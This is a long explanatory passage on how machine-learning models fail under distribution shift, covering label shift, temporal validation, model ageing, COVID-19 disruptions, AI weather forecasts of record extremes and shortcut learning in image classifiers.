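Label shift, a change in how common each class is, can make a detector much less useful even if its error rates stay the same. If a detector catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of everything else, and the condition falls from 20% of inputs to 2%, the share of its flags that are correct drops from about 82% to 27%.

| Per 1,000 inputs | Condition at 20% | Condition at 2% |
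|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 20 |
| True cases caught | 180 | 18 |
| Other inputs | 800 | 980 |
| False alarms | 40 | 49 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 180/220 = 82% | 18/67 = 27% |

In general, if the condition makes up a share $p$ of the inputs, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)}$$

About one in four alarms now points to a real problem, down from four in five, and staff may stop responding. Developers sometimes introduce this kind of shift from the start by balancing their data so that half the examples are true cases, which helps a model learn the difference between the classes. If this detector were tested on balanced data, 95% of its alarms would be right.

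If label shift is the only change, designers can estimate the new $p$ without any new labels. The detector raises an alarm on a share $q = 0.9p + 0.05(1-p)$ of inputs, so $p = (q - 0.05)/0.85$. When alarms fall to 6.7% of inputs, the formula gives 2%. But this estimate is right only if the detector still catches 90% of cases and still raises false alarms on 5% of other inputs. Alarms would also fall to 6.7% if the condition were as common as before but a dirty lens had cut the share of cases caught to 13.5%. To tell the two situations apart, somebody has to check inputs that raised no alarm. Out of every 1,000 inputs, 933 raise no alarm, and these include 2 missed cases under label shift but 173 with the dirty lens.

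### Why random splits overstate durability

To find out how long a model will stay accurate, its designers have to test it on records from a later period than its training data. Many instead test it on a random portion of all their records.

A model that predicts well on randomly chosen test records can fail on later ones. Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, predicted the fuel consumption of a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker from about 3.88 million sensor records, taken once a second between August 2024 and June 2025. They scored the predictions by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model no better than always giving the average, and negative for anything worse. When they split the records at random into training and test sets, two popular methods that combine many decision trees scored 0.99 and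 0.98. When they trained the same methods on earlier records and tested them on later ones, the scores were −0.36 and −0.10.

A ship's readings barely change from one second to the next. If a random 80% of the records go into training, 96% of the test records have at least one neighbour, a second earlier or later, in the training set. A flexible model can score well by predicting nearly the same value for a test record as for its neighbour. The 0.99 therefore measures how well the model fills short gaps in voyages it has already seen, but somebody planning the next voyage needs to know how well it predicts voyages it hasn't seen. Chittamuru and colleagues report that most earlier studies of ship fuel used random splits. One study they review reached an $R^2$ of 0.9977 on data from fewer than five days.

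*ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data for detecting attacks on industrial control systems, lists random splits of time-ordered records as a recurring weakness. Designers who split by date can still leak information if they tune an alarm threshold on the test period or use time windows that straddle the boundary between the training and test periods.

The overstatement is often much smaller than it was for the icebreaker. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured it in AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen other case (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Ignoring time order inflated the AUC by 0.023 on average across 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, and the effect was close to zero on datasets without real drift. Random splits mislead most when neighbouring records are nearly identical and the later period differs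 from the earlier one, and the icebreaker's records seem to have had both problems.

### How fast models age

In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) compared types of neural network on data that included 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors taken between 1905 and 2013. The networks had to classify each portrait as male or female. Holzinger and Colletti trained each network on all the portraits up to a cut-off year, then tested it on held-out portraits from that year and on portraits from later years. They repeated this for successive cut-off years.

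Convolutional networks, which build their answer from small local patterns in the image, were right about 93% of the time at the cut-off and 79% of the time on images from later years, a loss of about 14 points. A small network with no built-in assumptions about images lost only 7 points, from 69% to about 62%. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that make a model most accurate in its own period are the first to lose their meaning as hairstyles, clothes and picture quality change.

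That may be right, but the simple network also started closer to chance, which is 50%. The convolutional networks lost 14 of their 43 points above chance, about a third, and the simple network lost 7 of its 19, a slightly larger share. On later years the convolutional networks were still 17 points better on average, although at the widest gaps every model was close to chance. A third group, networks that other researchers had already trained on large image collections, lost 8 to 10 points. Those collections may well have included pictures from the "future" years, in which case the comparison favours these networks.

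How fast a model's performance declines also depends on the task. When the same researchers used models to sort scientific papers by subject, most types of model lost only about 3 points of AUC (on a scale of 100).

A clinical study measures ageing relative to chance from the outset. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, used the records of mental-health patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, to predict suicide attempts within a year of a randomly chosen visit. They compared each old model with a new one trained in the year of the test, and averaged this quantity over the available years:

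$$\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{new}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{old}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{new}} - 0.5}$$

If a new model scores 0.80 and an old one 0.75, the loss is 0.05/0.30, or 17%. Over eight years, models trained on a single year's patients lost more than 17%, while models trained on all earlier years together lost 12.1%. The researchers' own method, ADAPT, lost 7.65%. It considers a range of plausible futures, each a mixture of the patterns found in past and current years, and picks the model that does best in the worst of them. Another cautious method lost only 5.16%, but it was the least accurate to begin with, so its slow decline is not a reason to prefer it.

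Some of the ageing may reflect how doctors recorded illness rather than any change in the patients, because American hospitals switched to a new set of diagnosis codes during the study period. The researchers also kept 20 patients without an attempt for every patient with one. This is sensible for training on a rare outcome, but it holds the outcome's frequency constant, and AUC does not depend on that frequency anyway. The percentages therefore do not include any harm from label shift.

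*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* calculates what losses of this size would mean for patients, using a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was trained on intensive-care records from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, it would miss one more of the 11 who developed sepsis than it would have in 2008 to 2010, and raise 7 more false alarms among the other 89.

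In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) tested whether designers could work out how a model will need to change and change it in advance. They used news text, scientific papers, yearbook portraits and satellite images of land use. They trained a model on one period after another, each time starting from the previous parameters, then tried to construct parameters suited to the future using only the resulting series of parameter sets. Some methods averaged past models. One shrank the latest parameters towards zero to make the model less confident, and another moved them further in the direction they had recently been moving.

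No method consistently beat using the latest model. Shrinking helped on two of the news tasks but did worse on several others. Continuing the trend generally made things worse. To see why, the researchers chose the size of the step by looking at future data, which a real designer could not do. The best step was often small and sometimes negative, meaning that moving the parameters backwards would have worked better. Most of the available datasets have only yearly snapshots, so more frequent snapshots might reveal trends that these do not.

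### The first months of COVID-19

When data go out of date gradually, people have time to notice, but in spring 2020 many inputs changed within weeks. Shoppers began buying different things, which disrupted the models that online shops used for recommendations, stock and fraud detection. Hospitals filled with patients who had COVID-19, a disease absent from all earlier records.

Many American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff of possible sepsis. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Between three weeks before that case and three weeks after, the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert therefore rose from 9% to 21%. At the University of Michigan,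 nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020.

Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so this does not show that the model was breaking down. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, which removed healthier patients and would have raised the share of patients with alerts even if nothing else had changed, but it cannot explain the 410 extra alerts. Either more patients were gravely ill, in which case many of the alerts may have been right, or the signs that used to indicate sepsis were now appearing in people with a different illness. The first would be largely label shift and the second concept drift, and as with the dirty lens, counting alerts is not enough to distinguish them. Even a correct alert could have been unhelpful, because hospitals had built their response around bacterial infection.

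Epic has since updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays and reports an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2, depending on the health system. Most hospitals would call that good discrimination, but the study also found that a low share of alerts were correct and that the alert burden was heavy.

Face masks provide a cleaner test, because the right answers stayed the same while the images changed. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) tested 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic on photographs of a million people, with masks drawn on digitally. The algorithms had to confirm that two pictures, one masked and one not, showed the same person. The best algorithms failed for about 0.3% of people without masks and about 5% with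 the largest masks. Some others that had failed less than 1% of the time without masks now failed on 20 to 50% of images, so accuracy before the change was a poor guide to accuracy after it.

By December 2020, some developers had already cut their algorithms' errors on masked faces by as much as a factor of ten, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces*, and the best algorithms failed between 2.4% and 5% of the time. So better preparation could prevent many of the errors masks caused, at least for the algorithms they had affected most. The remaining errors may be impossible to fix with any training data, since the largest masks hid about 70% of the face. The tests also used drawn-on masks, which fit better than real ones, so the true error rates may have been higher.

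### Why past data cannot show what will last

Behind these cases is an old philosophical argument. David Hume set out its core in the eighteenth century, and Nelson Goodman sharpened it in the twentieth. Applied to a learning system, it goes like this:

1. The system's evidence consists entirely of records made before some date.
2. For every regularity that fits those records, there is a rival that agrees with it on all of them and disagrees about what comes later.
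3. The records therefore support both equally, and cannot by themselves favour either.
4. It does not help to add that regularities have usually lasted. That is another regularity in past records, and it has a rival too: that they usually last until the date in question and not beyond it.
5. So past data alone cannot show which regularities will last.

The fourth step comes from Hume, who saw that any attempt to justify predictions by their past success assumes what it sets out to prove. The second comes from Goodman, who invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but an emerald first examined after that date would have to be blue to be grue.

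Goodman argued that "grue" seems contrived, and "green" the sensible choice, only because of the vocabulary we start with. We need a date to define "grue", but somebody who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need one to define "green". Preferring the simpler rule is reasonable, but the preference comes from the learner and not from the emeralds, as Mitchell said of inductive bias in general.

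Rival rules that fit the same data can arise naturally in practice. The records behind Google Flu Trends fitted the rule "this many searches mean this much flu" and the rule "this many searches mean this much flu as long as people search the way they do now" equally well. Nothing in the records separated the two until search habits changed. This problem has the same form as Zhao's proof about snow, with the future in place of the missing weather. Madaan and colleagues similarly conclude from their experiments that, without strong assumptions about how the world changes, "the future can be arbitrarily different".

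The argument seems sound, but it depends heavily on the word "alone". It does not follow that all regularities are equally likely to break, or that nobody can have good reason to expect some to hold. The argument also applies to human experts and to the laws of physics, which people rely on every day.

### What mechanisms and retraining can do

Knowing how something works can provide further reasons to trust a prediction. An engineer who knows that braking distance grows with the square of speed can fit that curve to the slow-speed data and correctly predict the distance at 100 km/h. She also knows what would upset the prediction, such as ice or worn tyres. Her physics rests on past observation too, as Hume would point out, but people have tested it under far more varied conditions than any one dataset contains. Its failure at 100 km/h would therefore be much more surprising than the failure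 of a straight line fitted to the same data.

The icebreaker study offers some support. Its researchers included a simple physical formula in which the water's resistance depends on the cube of the ship's speed, and fitted it to the ship's own records. When tested on later records, the formula beat every tree-based model that had the same inputs. But plain linear models did better still, so knowing the physics was not essential in this case. A rigid model that could not memorise individual moments may have been enough. For many tasks, such as predicting suicide attempts, nobody has such a reliable formula.

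Frequent retraining also helps, because the patterns a model has learned don't need to last as long. In the suicide-risk study, the model trained on all earlier years lost about 5% after two years and 12% after eight. CSET suggests that continual updating works best when fresh data arrive constantly and no single decision is critical, as in web search or machine translation.

The correct answers often arrive late. A bank that makes a five-year loan may have to wait five years to learn whether the borrower repaid it in full. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, used 1.35 million loans to simulate different policies for updating a model. Intervening only when the data had shifted enough cut retraining-related costs by about 73% compared with retraining every year, with a modest loss in the model's ability to rank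 borrowers. The saving depends on assumed costs, which set retraining at five times the cost of a simple adjustment to the predicted probabilities. The simulation also seems to treat each year's outcomes as known in time for the next, which few lenders could count on.

Designers can avoid waiting for labels by watching for changes that show up without them. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, did this for a model that predicted deaths in seven Toronto hospitals, using records of 143,049 patients. They compared the model's recent outputs with earlier ones and updated it when a statistical test signalled a shift, which improved its predictions during the pandemic. The test found no shift when they treated the pandemic as a single block, but it detected one in April 2020 when they used a moving 14-day window.

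Their results also show that an ordinary change can be harmful. At one hospital, the number of BNP blood tests for heart failure fell. After that shift, the model's AUC for patients with diseases of the nervous system dropped by 0.26. A change to a more sensitive version of another heart test, which sounds more serious, produced no detectable shift.

Each retrained model depends on recent patterns lasting until the next update. After a sudden change, the old model stays in use until someone has noticed the change, collected examples and tested a replacement, and at first there are few examples to collect. Retraining can also go wrong when the system's own outputs have shaped the new records. Even frequent retraining cannot supply examples of events that have not happened yet, such as record-breaking weather.

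## Events missing from the record: experiments with weather forecasting models

Weather forecasting is a good way to test how a machine learning model handles events missing from its training data. Most AI weather models learn from the same public dataset, ERA5, usually starting with data from 1979. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made ERA5 by combining past observations with a physical model to reconstruct the global atmosphere. Researchers can look up exactly what a model learned from, delete part of it and retrain the model. They can use physics to work out which missing events are still possible, and they can check forecasts against the actual weather within days. Climate scientists use the term "gray swan" for an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

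Physics-based forecasting models, a standard of comparison for AI models, solve equations of atmospheric motion. *Beyond the record* (2026), a study of AI forecasts of extremes, points out that nothing in these equations changes when the weather passes a historical record. An AI model instead learns from past examples how the atmosphere changes over six or twelve hours. It then uses each prediction as the input for the next to forecast ten days or more ahead.

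### Deleting the strongest storms

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI model can learn from weak tropical cyclones how strong ones develop. Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, range in strength from Category 1 to Category 5. Lower air pressure at the centre, measured in hectopascals (hPa), means a stronger storm. The researchers prepared five versions of the 1979 to 2015 training data for an AI model called FourCastNet.

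| Training data | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | Every moment with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, a quarter of the data |
| Random removal | The same amount of data, chosen at random from moments without strong cyclones |
| No strong cyclones in the Western Pacific | Moments with a pressure below 988 hPa in that part of the tropics |
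| No strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | Moments with a pressure below 988 hPa in that part of the tropics |

In ERA5, 988 hPa corresponds roughly to Category 3, so the second dataset had almost nothing stronger than Category 2. The researchers trained 25 models, five on each dataset with different random starting parameters, so that the result would not depend on one random start. They tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. Each model forecast each storm from 51 slightly different initial conditions, for a total of 5,100 forecasts per dataset.

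Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour within a day in 2023, is a typical case. Models trained on the full data, or on data with random parts removed, predicted in almost every forecast that Lee would reach Category 5, though about a day later than it did. Models trained without strong cyclones predicted in every forecast that Lee would weaken at first and then recover slowly, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days.

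The pattern was the same for the 20 storms taken together. When the training data contained no strong cyclones, the forecast storms strengthened until their pressure approached 988 hPa, then almost stopped strengthening. If a forecast began after a storm had passed that level, the models predicted that it would weaken towards the range in their training data. None of these forecasts reached the real storm's lowest pressure.

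This kind of error is dangerous because a forecaster would have seen a plausible storm of moderate strength and no sign that anything was wrong. The usual scores would not have revealed the error, because the models trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on average weather, on weaker cyclones and even on the paths of the Category 5 storms. Extreme storms are too rare to change a global average noticeably, much as the night images hardly changed the obstacle detector's test error.

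The models with random removal had just as little data and did well, so the amount of data was not the problem. A lack of low pressures was not the problem either, since the data without strong tropical cyclones still included many winter storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. But those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw it from condensing water vapour, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two. Sun and his co-workers also found that even the models trained on the full data produced forecasts that violated a basic balance between wind and pressure near a cyclone's centre, yet these models forecast the storms' strength fairly well. Having examples of strong tropical cyclones in the training data apparently mattered more than getting the physics right.

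Removing strong cyclones from only one ocean harmed the forecasts much less. The models forecast that every Category 5 test storm in that ocean would strengthen, often to pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 test storms in the Western Pacific, the forecasts were about as good as those from models trained on the full data. The Western Pacific was the harder test because about half of the strong cyclones in the record occurred there, compared with fewer than a tenth in the North Atlantic.

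The experiment used one early model, which the researchers chose because it takes relatively little computation to train, though each of the 25 versions still took about a week on four high-end processors. They expect newer models to share the weakness because they learn in the same basic way, but the experiment did not test this. The gap between Category 2 and Category 5 is also wide, and a model that cannot bridge it might still manage a smaller one.

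### Learning from other regions

The contrast between the two kinds of deletion suggests two ways a model could forecast an unprecedented event. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) calls them extrapolation, which means learning from weaker events, and translocation, which means learning from physically similar events that were at least as strong but happened somewhere else.

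They count an event as out of distribution if at least one variable exceeds every value in the training data for that location. Such an event is a regional gray swan if similar events at least as strong occur elsewhere in the data, and a global gray swan if they do not. A Category 5 storm was therefore a global gray swan for the models trained without any strong cyclones, but a regional one for the models whose training data lacked them in only one ocean.

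The main case is the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. Averaged over a 100 by 100 kilometre square around the city, 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours. The most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, still forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing and location right but forecast only about 25 mm. ECMWF's physics-based model predicted the event quite accurately.

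The training data included many storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere that brought as much rain or more, so GraphCast could have forecast more than 50 mm for Dubai without extrapolating. To test whether it relied on those storms, the researchers capped the rainfall in them at 30 mm per 12 hours, left the Dubai records unchanged and trained GraphCast further on the altered data. Its forecast for Dubai dropped to slightly above 30 mm. It still predicted the storm's winds and pressures correctly, and its average skill across 72 other dates hardly changed.

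This is good evidence that GraphCast used rainfall from other regions. It is weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate, because the experiment capped heavy rainfall instead of deleting the storms. The altered data included many powerful storms with rainfall capped at 30 mm, so even a system that was good at extrapolating would learn that heavy rain has a ceiling. Sun and colleagues do not rule out some extrapolation.

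They also found that GraphCast underestimates extremes that its training data do contain. In five of the heaviest rainstorms of this type from 2020 to 2023, more than 90 mm fell in 12 hours. The five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm, although the training data included a storm with 126 mm. Smoothing is part of the cause. If heavy rain will fall in one of two valleys and nobody can tell which, a model that minimises squared error will forecast half the amount in both. FuXi's forecasts are smoother at longer lead times, which probably explains its low figure for Dubai. One day ahead, it forecast 44 mm, well above the local maximum in its training data.

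### Generating storms beyond the training range

A second deletion experiment seems to contradict the first. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) built StormGen, a model that generates many possible continuations of a storm from its first hours of rain. They trained it on rainfall over southeast Texas from 2015 to 2024, after removing the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity. One of these was Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017.

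StormGen generated 32 continuations for each withheld storm. In a typical case, 34.4% of them came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real storm's duration and its peak, and this share did not fall steadily as the storms became more severe. So a learned model can produce rainfall patterns outside the range of its training examples.

However, the researchers asked StormGen for an extreme storm, so it did not have to work out that one was coming. FourCastNet had no such instruction, and its failure was that it did not forecast the storm's growth. The Texas experiment also withheld storms based on their combination of duration and intensity, so some of them may have lasted no longer than storms in the training data, or been no more intense. StormGen's rainfall estimates were also not very accurate. For Harvey, starting from a single hour of rain, its middle estimate for two Houston watersheds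 was 268 mm over the next 24 hours, compared with a reference figure of 168 mm. StormGen may be useful to engineers who want to test flood defences on storms that have not happened yet, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether an AI model would warn of such a storm.

### Two verdicts on record-breaking weather

Results from a single storm or a single model can be misleading, so two groups have compared AI and physics-based models on very large numbers of records. They reached opposite conclusions within six months.

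*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. The study divides the land surface outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. It counts a temperature or wind speed as a record if it went beyond every value in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same cell and calendar month. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

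The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all weather in 2020, but HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in the first few days. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if there were a soft ceiling near the most extreme value in the training data. The pattern was the same in 2018.

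Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that comparing the three AI models with HRES compares two different kinds of forecast. Each AI model gives a single value, and training by squared error pushes that value towards the average of the possible outcomes given the current weather. HRES simulates one possible course of events, which may or may not include an extreme.

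An invented example shows why this matters. The July record at some place is 38°C. Three days ahead, the best available knowledge implies a 25% chance of 40°C and a 75% chance of 34°C. The single value with the lowest expected squared error is the average:

$$0.25 \times 40 + 0.75 \times 34 = 35.5$$

This value minimizes squared error over all such days, but a model that gives it will never forecast a record and will be 4.5 degrees too low each time one occurs. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a mathematical analysis of AI weather models, likewise attributes the underestimation of extremes to the loss function and the training data rather than the network's design.

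Wessel and his co-workers prefer to compare probabilities. They used two AI models that produce ensembles (sets of several dozen different forecasts) and compared them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on the heat of 2022. An ensemble's probability $p$ of a record is the share of its forecasts that exceed the old record. The Brier score is the average of $(p - o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the record fell and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. In the example, the correct forecast is 25%.

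For heat records forecast three days ahead, the Brier score of Google's WeatherNext 2 was 24% lower than that of the physics-based ensemble, and the score of the other AI model, WeatherGen, was 21% lower. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

Some of this gap comes from a known weakness of the physics-based ensemble, whose forecasts are too similar to one another and too often not hot enough. A routine statistical correction cut its share of missed records to between 9% and 16%, no worse than the AI models. But the corrected ensemble forecast records too often, and its Brier score was only 14% better than the uncorrected ensemble's. The AI models' advantage on heat therefore seems real, at least for one variable in one year.

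The result also depends on which data count as the truth. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the operational analysis that Wessel and colleagues mainly used contains 795,818, but only 317,268 records appear in both. The AI models lost much of their advantage when judged against ERA5, and the physics-based ensemble beat them on some measures. The AI models did better than the ensemble again when judged against readings from 5,778 weather stations, which neither AI model had trained on directly. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days, but about half of the station records were hotter than every one of its forecasts.

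### Can both verdicts be right?

The objection that the forecasts are of different kinds explains why the AI models in the April study predicted so few records and fell short on those that occurred. It does not fully explain why HRES did better, because being a single simulation is no advantage on record days. A single simulation based on the same knowledge as the average in the example would show 40°C a quarter of the time and 34°C otherwise, regardless of what then happened. On record days it would also be 4.5 degrees too low on average, and its mean squared error would be 27, compared with 20.25 for the forecast of 35.5°C.

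HRES must have had some other advantage. The AI models may have identified the exceptional days correctly but compressed the values at the top of the scale, which recalibration can undo. *Beyond the record* cites work showing that, after the same statistical recalibration, single-value AI forecasts often contain more information about extremes than HRES does. This suggests that the advantage of HRES was not extra information about those days. Nor does HRES seem to have been predicting records too often, since Zhang and colleagues found that it forecast about the right number. Compression would still be a fault in the AI models near the edge of their data, but a milder one than failing to detect record weather.

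The two studies may also have tested something easier than extrapolation. A warm day in March can break the March record with a temperature that is normal for the same place in May, or for a place further south in March. A model could probably forecast many such records by translocation, and neither study separates them from records without any precedent in similar weather elsewhere. FourCastNet could not use translocation when the researchers had removed strong cyclones from the whole of the tropics, so its failure is compatible with good forecasts of local heat records. The objection about averages does not undermine the FourCastNet experiment, because all 25 models used the same loss function and only the data differed.

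On this reading, AI models can forecast many local records at least as well as physics-based models, but nobody has shown that they can forecast an event with no counterpart anywhere in their training data. *Beyond the record* concludes that its results challenge the claim that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes, but *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), an overview from the same month, still treats unprecedented extremes as a fundamental limitation. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation, and suggest more experiments that remove extreme events from the training data and retrain the models. Repeating the FourCastNet experiment with a probabilistic model would be the most informative next step.

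### Good tracks, weak winds

The newer models have improved much more at forecasting a tropical cyclone's track than its strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared probabilistic AI models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 cyclones. Of the 41 storms from the 2025 season whose tracks could be scored, FGN, the AI model behind WeatherNext 2, gave better track forecasts for about 90%. But FGN and the other AI model in that comparison underestimated peak winds, while the ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference.

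Accurate track forecasts are weak evidence about how a model handles events missing from its training data, because the large-scale winds that steer a cyclone are not rare. This is also why FourCastNet could forecast the paths of storms whose strength it got badly wrong. Forecast peak winds that are too weak do not necessarily mean that strong storms were missing from the training data. ERA5 itself understates the peak winds of cyclones, partly because its grid is too coarse to resolve them. In Suresh and Guttag's terms, this is measurement bias, and more years of the same data would not fix it. After further training on better operational data, the AI models still produced storms about as weak as those in ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues think this may be a lasting effect of the earlier training. The models did reproduce the tendency of stronger winds to go with lower pressure. Across forecasts,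 the rank correlation between the two was −0.83 for FGN, close to the −0.88 in the reference data.

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, Google DeepMind's newest operational cyclone model. To address the measurement problem, the model was trained simultaneously on global weather data and an expert-curated record of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, with their actual wind speeds. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its average track error five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. Its wind speed error three days ahead was 3.75 knots smaller than that of a specialised American physics-based model with a much finer grid.

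WeatherNext Cyclones also did well at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds rise by 30 knots or more within 24 hours. One common score is the number of correct warnings divided by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and missed cases. WeatherNext Cyclones reached 0.5, and the leading operational models were just below 0.3.

Alet and colleagues say their results challenge the view that machine learning performs poorly on extreme events, and that training on both kinds of data bypasses the scarcity of extremes. The first claim is fair for cyclones. The second needs care, because the model overcame a shortage of good measurements by learning from thousands of real cyclones, including the strongest from every ocean. This is the opposite of the FourCastNet experiment, and it does not show how well the model would forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data.

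*The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reports that DeepMind's model gave forecasters unusual confidence that Hurricane Melissa would intensify rapidly, about three days before it struck Jamaica in October 2025. WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026) puts Melissa's sustained winds at around 185 miles per hour, among the strongest on record in the Atlantic. The storm was a severe test of the forecast, but it did not test whether the model could extrapolate, because the training data included other storms of the highest category. The US National Hurricane Center also warned against judging a model by one storm.

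The center added the DeepMind model to some of the forecast blends its staff consult in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Blending makes sense because AI and physics-based models tend to make different errors. When Alet and colleagues added their model to a standard blend, track error fell by 28% on average and wind speed error by 6%. At longer ranges, the existing blend predicted wind speed better than the AI model alone.

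Sometimes the models disagree so much that an average is of little use. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that in October 2026, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle. Two hurricane specialists told the station that they do not know why the AI model gets a forecast right. Without knowing why, a forecaster can't easily tell whether the model's past successes are a good guide to the next storm.

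## Shortcuts: how a model learns the wrong feature from skewed data

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably in deployment. If nearly all the cows in a photo collection stand on grass, a model can learn to identify cows by the grass and then miss a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) groups many such failures under this name and distinguishes them from overfitting, which a test on held-out data reveals. A model that relies on grass passes that test because the held-out photos come from the same collection.

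### Why training picks the background

Suppose a designer wants a model to tell cows from camels, and the collection has equal numbers of each. The background (grass or sand) agrees with the label in 95% of the images. The animal's shape, as far as the model can make it out, gives the right answer in 90%. The table counts 1,000 images in the training collection and 1,000 in a new setting where the background agrees with the label only 20% of the time. (The figures are invented, and the two cues err independently.)

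| Per 1,000 images | Training collection | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues right | 855 | 180 |
| Only the background right | 95 | 20 |
| Only the shape right | 45 | 720 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 80 |
| Accuracy of the background rule | 95% | 20% |
| Accuracy of the shape rule | 90% | 90% |

In the training collection, shape and background disagree on 140 images, and the background is right on 95 of those. The most accurate rule therefore follows the background whenever they disagree. Shape can affect how confident the model is, but it never changes the answer. Training moves the parameters towards this rule, which also scores higher on the held-out test, at 95% compared with 90% for shape.

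In the new setting, the background rule does worse than a coin toss. The shape rule is more accurate wherever the background agrees with the label less than 90% of the time, so choosing the rule that scores best on the held-out test gives the wrong rule for all of those places.

Creager (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, describes an experiment on images of handwritten digits in which colour is correlated with the label in training, but the correlation is reversed in the test. The experimenter can lower the accuracy achievable from shape alone by making some of the labels wrong. Standard training did well on the test when colour predicted the training labels less accurately than shape did, and poorly when colour predicted them more accurately.

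### The tank story

Lecturers have long illustrated the problem with a story about the US Army. In the story, researchers trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs, and it worked perfectly until the Army tried it on new photographs. The training photographs with tanks were all taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

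The tank story, as usually told, is undocumented. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, none of which leads to an original source. They differ on the decade, the country, the kind of tank, and whether the tanks were photographed in sunny or cloudy weather. The story probably began with a talk in the early 1960s, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested from the audience that the network might only be distinguishing bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have established whether he was right. Another popular example, a classifier that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow behind them, did exist, but its makers had trained it badly on purpose to see whether people would notice.

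### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a convolutional network on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai to detect pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

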